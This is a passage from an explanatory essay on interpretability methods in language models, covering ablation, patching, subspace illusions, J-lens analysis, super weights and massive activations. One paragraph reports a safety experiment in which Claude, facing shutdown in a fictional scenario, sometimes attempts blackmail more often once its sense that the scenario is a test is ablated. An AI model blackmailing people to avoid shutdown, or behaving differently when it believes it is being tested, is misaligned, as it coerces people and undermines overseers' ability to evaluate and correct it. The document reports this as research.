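The theory also shows how little researchers need to specify about what a component computes in an ablation study. In *Causal Abstraction*, the high-level model for such a study needs only an input, an output and a switch Z. Z is 0 if the component has the value that the input would normally give it, and 1 otherwise. The high-level model's output is the network's normal output when Z is 0, and the degraded behaviour that the researcher expects from the ablation when Z is 1.

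For A, the model looks like this.

- If Z = 0, answer "yes" when x is at least two thirds.
- If Z = 1, answer "yes" when x is at least 2.

The ablation succeeds if the real network does what the model predicts. But nothing in the model represents the doubled value, which is why Geiger and colleagues say that ablation tests *whether* a network uses a concept, not *how* it uses it.

The gap is clearer in a second network, where A is 1 on every input and Y = 2x × A + B. Ablating A still leaves Y equal to x, so the three-variable model fits as well as before, but A now holds no information about x and only lets the doubled value through. Patching distinguishes the two networks. Taking A from the run with x = 3 and putting it into the run with x = 1 gives Y = 7 in the original network. In the second network, this replaces a 1 with another 1, so Y stays at 3.

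Researchers usually test a circuit by cutting every connection outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. Geiger and colleagues represent this test with the same three variables, except that Z now indicates whether the outside connections are cut. The test has the same limitation, because passing it shows that the circuit is enough for the behaviour under that kind of ablation, but not which algorithm the circuit runs.

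This matters to the dispute about parts and wholes because interventionists can accept a causal claim from an ablation alone. In both networks, A causes the answer. Explaining what A contributes requires a model with more variables, which creates more chances to choose the wrong ones.

### Patches that wake an unused pathway

Distributed alignment search can also find a direction that the network doesn't ordinarily use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Their concern is with patching a subspace, meaning one or more directions in activation space, and leaving the rest of the activation alone. If $P$ is the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying in the subspace, patching from input $a$ into input $b$ gives

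$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_b + P(h_a - h_b)$$

The problem arises when the subspace mixes two kinds of direction. A *disconnected* direction varies with the feature under study but has no effect on the output. A *dormant* direction hardly varies with the feature but would affect the output if it took an unusual value. Patching a mixture of the two lets variation in the disconnected direction change the dormant direction's value.

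Adding two variables to the small network is enough to produce the effect. The first, E = 6x, is disconnected because nothing uses it. The second, D, is dormant because it is 0 on every input, but it is added into the sum, so that Y = A + B + D. The intervention patches the combination E + D from x = 3 into x = 1 and keeps E − D at its value for x = 1.

| | E | D | E + D | E − D | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
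| Normal run, x = 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Normal run, x = 3 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| x = 1, with E + D from x = 3 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 9 |

The patched run gives the output for x = 3, although A and B still have their values from x = 1. The reverse patch, from x = 1 into x = 3, gives 3. If a researcher aligns the copied value in the tripling model with one sixth of E + D, the model's interchange intervention accuracy is 100% across all pairs of inputs. But on ordinary runs, D is always zero, and neither E nor D carries any effect of x to Y. The patch activates a path that exists in the network but that no normal input uses.

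Using more directions isn't a safeguard. Makelov and colleagues show that adding directions that barely change with the feature can turn a misleading direction into a misleading subspace of any modest size. A high-dimensional activation space probably has many such directions. A better check in this example is to patch E and D completely, instead of only one combination of them. Then E becomes 18, D stays at 0 and Y stays at 3. A large effect from patching part of an activation should arouse suspicion when patching the whole activation has no effect.

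Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They also blamed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had seen in practice on how those researchers trained and evaluated their subspaces. The first point has some force, because a direction that does carry information to the output usually won't line up perfectly with what later layers use. Some part of it will be disconnected, so finding a disconnected part isn't enough to discredit an explanation.

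Still, no redefinition makes E + D the route by which this network gets from x to Y. On Woodward's theory, E + D is a cause of Y because overwriting it changes Y, but it is a mistake to infer that x normally influences Y through E + D. An intervention can show that a variable is able to change the output without showing that it does so in ordinary use. This intervention shows only the first, because it gives the dormant direction an unusual value.

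### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

The sum and difference of A and B are linear combinations, and most work on causal abstraction allows only linear maps, although the definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, however complicated, then under a few assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it.

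- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite strings of text do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network's layers can match the order in which the algorithm computes its variables.
- The network gets the task right.

Most of these conditions are mild. For instance, Sutter and colleagues show that an untrained transformer will almost certainly meet the condition that different inputs produce different activations, if one ignores rounding.

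The result holds because, if every input produces different activations, a powerful enough map can recover the input from them. The map can then compute the answer the algorithm would give and select activations that make the network output it. The patch will have the predicted effect, even though the map runs the algorithm instead of the network.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They compared maps that use individual neurons as they are, linear maps, and non-linear maps made from a small reversible neural network. For the hierarchical equality task, they used a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer that was over 99% accurate without interventions. With linear maps, they found the two equality checks in the early layers, but scores fell sharply in the third layer. With non-linear maps, scores were close to the maximum in every layer,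 so the checks no longer appeared to be confined to the early layers. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues also used a language task in which a prompt introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested it on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only those with at least 160 million learned the task, yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. The 410-million-parameter model starts to get the task right at about training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training began. The fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models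 scored worse than the same models with random weights.

A network that can't solve a task can't be using an algorithm that solves it. So a near-perfect score on an untrained model is strong evidence that the score no longer measures anything about how the model itself works.

Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof an extreme form of overfitting, and the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. They tested the maps they did learn on examples kept out of training. Not every algorithm fit in practice. One that merely copies the first object and then computes the answer scored around 50% with all three kinds of map, on a task with two possible answers. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, since the information seems to be present in the network.

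### Whether linear maps are a principled limit

One way out is to keep the maps linear, and Sutter and colleagues' own results give this some support. For the 410-million-parameter model, the score with a linear map rose as the model improved at the task and approached 100% only at the end of training. That score is much more useful than one that is perfect throughout training.

The case for linear maps also depends on how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though some of these models have features that need several dimensions. But smaller recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can develop layered, "onion"-like representations that no linear map can separate.

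A model trained on the board game Othello seemed to be another exception, since researchers first found a non-linear representation of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a linear one by asking whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. So a representation can look non-linear because researchers have chosen the wrong variable.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues prefer not to build linearity into the theory because they worry that it could rule out meaningful structure. They want to treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. The appeal of this approach depends on excluding maps that no experiment will refute. Researchers who trained *probes*, small models that read a concept off a network's activations, had a similar problem, because a complex probe might memorise the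 concept instead of finding it. They tried penalising complexity and controlling for memorisation but did not agree on a solution.

The untrained Pythia models are a concrete case of Franklin-Hall's general complaint about variables. Every patch was a well-defined intervention on a well-defined variable, with a regular effect on the output. Woodward seems to have seen this kind of difficulty. In a footnote, he doubts that his conditions are sufficient for causation from a higher level to a lower one, because a variable might meet them but be too scattered to match anything people could measure or manipulate at the higher level. He would like to require some coherence, like that of a gas when a heat bath warms all its molecules together, but he says he doesn't know how to state the condition precisely.

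## Whether a component and the output are separate enough to be cause and effect

When a head adds to the logit for "Rome" and the model answers "Rome", the four views disagree about whether the head caused the output mainly if its contribution is part of the output. In that case, Lewis denies that the head's activity is a cause, Friend allows that it is one as long as the output could have lacked that part, and Craver would say that the activity helps make up the output. Interventionists would not put the activity and the output in the same causal model if nobody could set them separately. If the contribution isn't part of the output, all four views can accept that the head is a cause.

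"Output" can mean the word the model produces, the probabilities of the possible next words, a single logit, the final vector in the residual stream, or the list of everything the components added to that vector. A component can affect some of these without affecting others. For instance, if it raises every logit by 1, the probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Only the list plainly has the component's contribution as a part. It is harder to say whether the final vector or the logit does, because each is a sum.

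### Writing a logit as a sum

The final vector in the residual stream is the sum $h_L = h_0 + \sum_i c_i$, where $h_0$ is the token's original vector and $c_i$ is what component $i$ added at the last token position. To get the logit $z$ for a token, the model takes the dot product of $h_L$ with a fixed vector $w$ belonging to that token, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

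$$z = w \cdot h_L = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_i w \cdot c_i$$

The number $w \cdot c_i$ is component $i$'s direct contribution to the logit.

Layer normalisation complicates this because a transformer rescales the final vector before computing the logits. In the simplest versions, it divides the vector by a number $s$ that measures the vector's overall size, so a component's direct contribution becomes $w \cdot c_i / s$. These contributions still add up to the logit, but $s$ depends on the whole vector, so removing one component rescales the contributions of all the others.

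Suppose the final vector is (3, 4) and $s$ is its length, 5. The logits for "Rome" and "Paris" are the first and second entries divided by $s$, or 0.6 and 0.8. One component added (0, 4), so its direct contribution to "Rome" is zero. But without it the vector is (3, 0), $s$ is 3, and the logit for "Rome" rises to 1, even though no other component did anything differently. Adding and subtracting contributions therefore works only if the researcher keeps $s$ at its original value.

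### Direct and total effects

Suppose that $s$ is fixed and that only three components contribute to the logit for "Rome". Their contributions are +2, +1 and −0.5, so the logit is 2.5. If the first contribution disappears and the others stay the same, the logit must be 0.5. We can work this out from the three numbers without running the model again.

Now suppose a researcher ablates the first component, lets the rest of the model run normally, and measures a logit of 1.7. The extra 1.2 comes from later components, whose outputs changed because they received a different residual stream. Perhaps the second component now contributes +1.9 and the third −0.2.

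The *direct effect* of a component is the difference it makes to the output when every other component's contribution stays as it was. Here it is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The *total effect* is the difference it makes when later components are free to respond, which here is 2.5 − 1.7 = 0.8. If $d_j$ is component $j$'s contribution on the normal run and $d'_j$ its contribution after the ablation, then

$$\underbrace{0.8}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{2}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{(1 - 1.9) + (-0.5 + 0.2)}_{\text{later components, } \sum_j (d_j - d'_j)}$$

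(What Mueller and colleagues call an indirect effect corresponds to the total effect here. They count from the network's input, so everything that passes through the component is indirect.)

Measuring the total effect can show a researcher how the rest of the network reacts, which the original three numbers don't include. Under Lewis's rule, that reaction can be an effect of the ablation, because the later components' activity is distinct from the first component's. Any dispute about parts and wholes is about the direct effect of 2.

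### Whether a summand is part of a sum

One can think of a contribution as a piece of the output, since what the first component added is still in the total unless a later component cancels it. On this reading, the final vector consists of its contributions as "Larry" consists of its letters. Removing a contribution then doesn't cause the vector to differ, because the missing piece is the difference. Friend could still call the contribution a cause, because it is an accidental part of the vector, since the same vector could have come from other contributions.

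One can also think of the total as a single quantity produced by the contributions, rather than a whole made up of them. Suppose a restaurant bill lists soup at £8, fish at £20 and a discount of £5, and comes to £23. The soup is part of the list, but it isn't part of the number 23, which could equally be the price of a bottle of wine. The discount is even less plausibly part of £23. Contributions to logits have the same problem. If two components contribute +10 and −9, the logit is 1, so the first contribution would be a part ten times the size of the whole.

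Timing also supports the second reading. The component runs before the model computes the logit, and a researcher can ablate the component and still overwrite the logit with 2.5. The two can therefore vary separately, as Woodward requires.

The first reading also has the odd consequence that the first component caused the logit to be lower, even though removing that component makes the logit fall. If the direct effect isn't causal, the component causally influences the logit only through the later components, and its presence made them contribute 1.2 less.

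Contributions can add up to an output even when the network didn't compute it by adding. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) divide an output among the units inside an image classifier. Their standard method, integrated gradients, moves from a baseline such as zero to the actual values in small steps and credits each unit with its share of the change. The shares sum to the output. Suppose a network computes A × B, with A = 2 and B = 3. Starting from zero, the method credits A and B with 3 each, which makes 6, but ablating A reduces the output to 0, not 3. So units' contributions aren't necessarily parts of the output just because they sum to it.

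For a logit, the second reading is more convincing, and a component can cause a logit it contributes to. The first reading is right if we want to explain what made up the final vector. "This head supplied most of the total" describes the total's composition, and on Lewis's view the head's contribution doesn't cause that composition.

### Choosing components by their effects

If researchers chose a component for its effect on the output, the result of ablating it can be unsurprising even when the component is quite separate from the output. Similarly, insecticides cause insects to die, but nobody needs an experiment to learn this, whereas they would need one to learn that a particular insecticide also kills fish.

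Melander and colleagues ran an experiment of this sort on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They looked for groups of channels (sets of units that respond to the same feature in different parts of an image) that contributed together to the winning logit. They then picked the groups most correlated with a class of image and ablated the channels with the largest weights. Ablating 2% of the channels for the class "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Some loss on black widows was predictable, given how the researchers chose the channels. It was less predictable that accuracy on other classes would change so little, or that choosing channels by contribution would require fewer of them than choosing by activation.

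Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, raise the same issue on a larger scale. They studied several of Anthropic's Claude models and looked for something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists posit in the brain, a small store of information that many processes can use and that people can report. (They take no position on whether the models have experiences.)

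Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, assigns a direction in activation space to every token in the vocabulary. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

$J_\ell$ is a table of slopes that measure how much a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final residual stream at the same or a later position $t'$, averaged over positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying $w$, the vector for a token's logit, by this table gives the token's *J-lens vector*, $v = wJ_\ell$. Leaving normalisation aside, a small change $\delta$ at layer $\ell$ changes the token's later logits by $v \cdot \delta$ on average.

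The older logit lens leaves out $J_\ell$, so it measures only a direct contribution. The J-lens includes what later layers usually do with a change, so it estimates an average total effect. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the activations they can build from a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

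A swap replaces one concept with another by measuring how much of each concept's J-lens vector an activation contains and exchanging the two amounts. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changes its top answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step like this, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time on the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

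### How much follows from the definition

The J-lens vector for "soccer" is defined by its effect on the output, as the direction that tends to make a model say "soccer". So when a model has picked soccer as its sport, and swapping that vector for the "rugby" one makes it say "rugby" instead, the result is close to what we should expect from the definition. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that one should expect some such result "by construction". It isn't guaranteed, because the definition concerns small changes and average prompts, whereas the experiment makes a large change on a particular prompt.

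Changing "8" to "6" is more like finding that the insecticide kills fish, since the "spider" vector is defined without reference to legs. But the "ant" vector might contain a little of the vector for "6", and the swap would then just insert the answer. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer at different layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If it had worked only by inserting the answer, the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

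They also found directions for concepts without using the J-lens, by comparing average activations on different prompts. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then tried swaps along each part. In the first task below, a swap succeeds if the new item becomes one of the model's five most likely outputs. In the second, it succeeds if the answer implied by the new concept becomes the most likely output.

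| Swap along | Naming an item the model has picked | Answering with an unstated step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the separate direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with relevant J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space parts carried only about 6–7% of the variance of the directions in the first task and 10–15% in the second, so their effects are large for their size. But this control is weaker than it looks, because Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to divide the directions, even though they found them without it. The remainder is what is left without the parts that tend to make the model say the relevant words, so it isn't surprising that it rarely makes the model say them. The second task is better evidence, because success there depends on a different word. The last row also helps, because in the second task the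 researchers held fixed the J-space values for the intermediate concept, not for the answer, and the remainder still lost most of its effect.

When they ablated the J-space more broadly, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a band of layers. As another precaution, they kept the vectors for any words among the model's ten most likely outputs on the normal run, which made it less likely that they were just deleting the answer. The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated step from near perfect to near zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell.

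The result that is hardest to attribute to the definition is that removing a vector defined by its tendency to make the model say a word made the model say that word more often. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied a country or something else without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it either to name the country or to name one that the sentence was not describing. Ablating the "France" vector in the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases, as the definition would suggest. Ablating it in a band of earlier layers left the model largely able to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Disturbing another concept from the same category by the same amount had a smaller effect.

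In one safety experiment, the same ablation had both a predictable and an unpredictable effect. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The researchers ablated J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The proportion of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, roughly as one would expect from removing directions that dispose it to use such words. But blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13, an effect that doesn't follow from the definition of "fictional".

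### Criticism of the J-space

In *No Space Like J-Space* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points to another claim that may rest partly on a definition. Gurnee and colleagues claim that "automatic" processing can bypass the J-space, but he notes that they don't define automatic processing exactly, except as the kind that doesn't need the J-space. They do say that independence from the J-space could serve as a working definition, which would make it true by definition that automatic processing bypasses the J-space.

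Experiments can establish which tasks bypass the component. Given a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made Claude say that the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish. Since the swap was the same in each case, the definition of the J-lens can't explain why only some of the answers changed.

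In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026), Erik Hoel calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. He argues that none of the study's controls can address his objection, because he objects to the method that all its experiments depend on. Even if he is right about consciousness, the causal claims are falsifiable, because a swap can fail to change an answer. Three in ten swaps failed in this way on the larger models.

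Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, discussed the study with Jack Lindsey, one of its authors, before publication. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they report that the study was still changing at the time, partly in response to their queries.

### Measuring the effect without mentioning the component

One test of whether a component is separate from the output is whether the effect can be measured without mentioning the component. For example, someone who has never heard of J-lens vectors can see an answer change from "8" to "6". But nobody can establish that Kim wrote "Larry" without checking that he wrote "rr".

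The test applies to what researchers measure, not to how they describe the cause. "Whatever caused the fire caused the fire" is uninformative, but that doesn't mean the fire had no cause. Likewise, Gurnee and colleagues define the "spider" vector by its effects, but they could specify the same vector as a list of numbers, and swapping it would still change the answer.

The researchers also ablated another set of components and report two results that differ in this respect. They chose the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that were best at passing J-lens vectors from one position to another. Ablating these heads changed the contents of the J-space: in the worst-affected layers, 67% of its top 25 words survived, compared with 86% when the researchers ablated random heads. That effect is separate from the heads, but measuring it requires the same J-lens vectors that the researchers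 used to choose them. They also inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model what it detected. With the heads ablated, it reported the concept 9% of the time, down from 54%, and anyone could measure that drop from the model's answers alone.

A result can pass the test without being informative. If a researcher freezes the later components and removes the component's contribution of +2, the logit will be 0.5, and the researcher can read that value without looking at the ablated component. The component really has caused a change, but the size of the change could be calculated in advance. The claim "this head contributes 2 to the logit", calculated by multiplying the head's own output by $w$, fails the test because it describes what the head produced. "Ablating this head lowers the logit by 0.8" passes, and nobody could have known the 0.8 without running the model again.

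## What an ablation shows when the output cannot do without the component

Some ablations ruin the output completely instead of only lowering a logit, and researchers then tend to call the component essential. The word has two meanings. In Lewis's sense, a part is essential to an event if the event could not have occurred without it. In the everyday sense, a component is essential if removing it makes the output fail.

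Something can be essential in one sense and not the other. In the small network, B is an essential part of computing 2x + x, since a process without B would be a different computation. But when x = 1, ablating B leaves the answer at "yes". Conversely, unplugging the computer from the wall stops the network from answering, although the same run could have taken place on battery power.

Experiments can only detect the second kind. An ablation shows what happens without the component, but not whether the altered run is still the same event, since that depends on how we describe the event. So even if the output collapses completely, we can't tell whether the component was an essential part in the sense that matters to Lewis and Friend. We also learn little about what the component does.

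### Needing a heartbeat

A *background condition* has to be in place for a behaviour to happen but doesn't help determine which behaviour it is. For example, a person needs a heartbeat to fill in a crossword, but the heart doesn't work out any of the answers, and the person needs it just as much to write in the wrong word as the right one.

Suppose that a researcher has two hypotheses about an attention head. On the first, the head works out the answer. On the second, it only keeps the later layers running normally. How far a failure F supports the first over the second depends on the ratio

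$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{works out the answer})}{P(F \mid \text{keeps things running})}$$

If the output would almost certainly fail without the head under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the failure favours neither. The failure is evidence against a third hypothesis, that the head does nothing, but researchers usually want to know more than that.

Testing the ablated network on other tasks helps to interpret the result. If removing the head spoils answers about capital cities but leaves arithmetic and translation intact, the head probably isn't something the network needs for every task. If all three fail, that is weaker evidence that the head only supports the network's general functioning, because a component can have a specific job that many tasks rely on, such as identifying the language of a text.

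Neuroscientists have met the same problem in zebra finches. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues describe how temporarily silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its singing at once. But if the region is permanently destroyed, the bird recovers its song. The paper attributes the immediate failure to the disturbance that sudden silencing causes in downstream circuits. Recovery alone wouldn't prove this, since other regions might have taken over the lost region's work, but it does show that the bird can sing without the region.

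### One weight in seven billion

Some parts of language models seem necessary for producing any coherent text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-7B produces gibberish when one particular weight, out of roughly seven billion, is set to zero. They call this a super weight. Most of the models they examined have no more than three, and none has more than six.

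They measured the damage partly by perplexity, which scores how badly a model predicts a text. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$th of $n$ tokens before seeing it, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\Big)$$

A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
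|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other very large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its main activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Removing the weight also lowers the model's scores on all seven tests and makes very common tokens more likely across many prompts, with the probability of a comma rising about tenfold. The example therefore doesn't show that the weight stores the fact that winters are cold.

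The super weight is in an early MLP, where it multiplies an already large number to produce an enormous activation. Setting the weight to zero shrinks that activation by 75%. Restoring the activation while leaving the weight at zero recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy (last row of the table), so the weight must also affect accuracy in ways other than through this activation.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A damaged model can evidently pick the likeliest of four answers much more easily than it can write text.

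They also conclude that the effect isn't universal, because zeroing the largest weights in five other models made no measurable difference. But Yu and colleagues locate super weights by the activations they produce, and point out that Llama-7B's super weight isn't its largest weight. Searching by size may therefore have missed super weights in the five models.

The same problem affects Subramanian and colleagues' most striking result. They trained OLMo-1B on the science test while letting only selected weights change. Training between 100 and 8,192 of the largest weights cut its accuracy from about 61% to about 25%, which is what guessing would achieve, whereas training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64%. They infer that a weight can be important without being a good one to train by itself. That is plausible, but a model has only a handful of super weights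 in the original sense, so most of the large weights they trained can't have been super weights.

Some models divide their MLPs into many small "experts" and use only a few for each token. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B makes the model produce repetitive, uninformative text.

### Constants that a model can't do without

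The enormous activations had already attracted attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found up to four of them among the roughly 40,000 activations in one hidden state of Llama 2 7B. The largest was about 2,600, while a typical activation was about 0.2. They appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, always in the same two dimensions, numbers 1415 and 2533. (The super weight that Yu and colleagues later found in this model feeds dimension 2533.)

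When Sun and colleagues set these activations to zero, the model's perplexity became too large to compute and its average accuracy fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead changed almost nothing, and perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations also did no harm.

So the model needs large numbers in these positions, but the numbers don't have to change with the input. Sun and colleagues compare them to bias terms, which are constants that a network adds regardless of its input. Similarly, a patient whose heart has been replaced by a pump running at a steady rate could still think.

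Some models depend less heavily on their massive activations. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues repeated both interventions on a wide range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). These are some of the perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
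| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. But substituting averages was harmless in nearly every model, even where substituting zeros was catastrophic.

More recent work helps explain what these constants do. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention among the tokens, and many heads send much of it to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), massive activations help by being so large that, after the usual rescaling, they outweigh everything else in the token's vector. The vector then looks almost the same for any first token, which gives the heads a fixed target. Near the end of the network, another block cancels the activations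 by adding equally large numbers with the opposite sign. The model therefore depends on activations that contribute almost nothing directly to the final vector.

The details are still in dispute. The same account assumes that a step in the early MLP passes certain values on nearly unchanged, but *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this holds for only a few models. It traces the spikes to the value of a single gating channel instead. According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, sinks limit how much the other tokens mix with one another, while massive activations limit how much those tokens mix with the sink.

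The 2026 study also trained models from scratch with different kinds of rescaling. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model had a peak activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1, while one of the altered designs had a peak of 92 and a perplexity of 10.0. A model that has learned to use massive activations can therefore depend on them even though the task doesn't require them. An ablation on the finished model can reveal that dependence, but not that a different model could do the task without them.

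### What to put in the component's place

Zeroing an activation and replacing it with its average are both ablations, but they can give very different results. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain the difference by distinguishing two ways that replacing an activation can do harm.

*Deletion* removes information that later components would have used. *Spoofing* gives them misleading information, because the replacement value may carry information of its own. That value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with information from other components and produce a state that the model never encountered in training. Only deletion measures how much the model relied on the component for information about the input.

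Researchers have several choices of replacement.

- *Zero ablation* inserts zero.
- *Mean ablation* inserts the component's average.
- *Resample ablation* inserts its value on another input chosen at random.
- *Counterfactual ablation* inserts its value on a closely matched input that differs in the relevant respect, which makes it a form of patching.
- *Optimal ablation*, which Li and Janson propose, inserts whichever constant does the least damage.

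If $M(X)$ is the model's normal output on input $X$, $M_A(X, a)$ its output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $L$ a measure of how far apart two outputs are, then the optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\big]$$

In the small network, suppose x is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so A is normally 0, 2, 4 or 6. Let the damage be the square of the change in Y.

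| Replacement for A | Average damage |
|---|---|
| Zero | (0 + 4 + 16 + 36) / 4 = 14 |
| A's value on a random input | 10 |
| A's average, 3 | (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5 |

Here the average is also the optimal constant, though in a real model it generally isn't. All three replacements delete all the information A carries about x, so the difference between 14 and 5 must come from what they put in A's place.

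No replacement that is independent of the input does less damage on average than the optimal constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the least damaging constant in the mixture.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small (2019), using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". They ablated each attention head and MLP separately. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their analysis, nearly nine tenths of the damage measured by zero ablation for a typical component was spoofing.

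Counterfactual ablation changes only the names in this case, so it creates few conflicts. The rank correlation between its ordering of the components and each other method's was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resampling ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. These figures come from one small model and one task, but a correlation of 0.59 is low enough that the choice of replacement value could easily change which heads end up in a circuit.

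Optimal ablation doesn't suit every purpose, though. It would assign almost no importance to Llama 2's massive activations, because a constant can replace them without hurting the model's performance. That score correctly reflects how little information they carry about the input, but it would badly mislead an engineer who wants to know whether they can be safely deleted.

### Values the component never takes

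Zero is an ordinary value for some components but far outside the usual range of others. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that replacing a component's output with its average instead of zero reduces the risk of producing activations that never occur in normal operation.

Setting a massive activation to zero moves it far outside its usual range. Sun, Chen and colleagues report that the largest one in Llama 2 7B has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141 across inputs, so zero is about 18 standard deviations from the mean. In Llama 2 13B, the distance is about 87 standard deviations. The later layers then receive a vector unlike anything they received in training.

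Mistral-7B's perplexity of 26 million also suggests that lost information isn't the main problem. A model with no information about the text could give every token in its vocabulary the same probability, and its perplexity would then equal the size of the vocabulary. No language model has a vocabulary of 26 million tokens, so Mistral must have been giving the right tokens far lower probabilities, on average, than a uniform guess would.

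Averages don't completely avoid the difficulty. With whole-number inputs, A is always even, so it never takes its average value of 3. Optimal ablation has the same weakness, because the best constant need not be a value the component takes on real inputs. Resampled values do occur on real inputs, but not necessarily alongside the other values in the run. This mismatch can matter more, as in the toy example, where resampling did twice as much damage as the average.

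### Wiggling the cause

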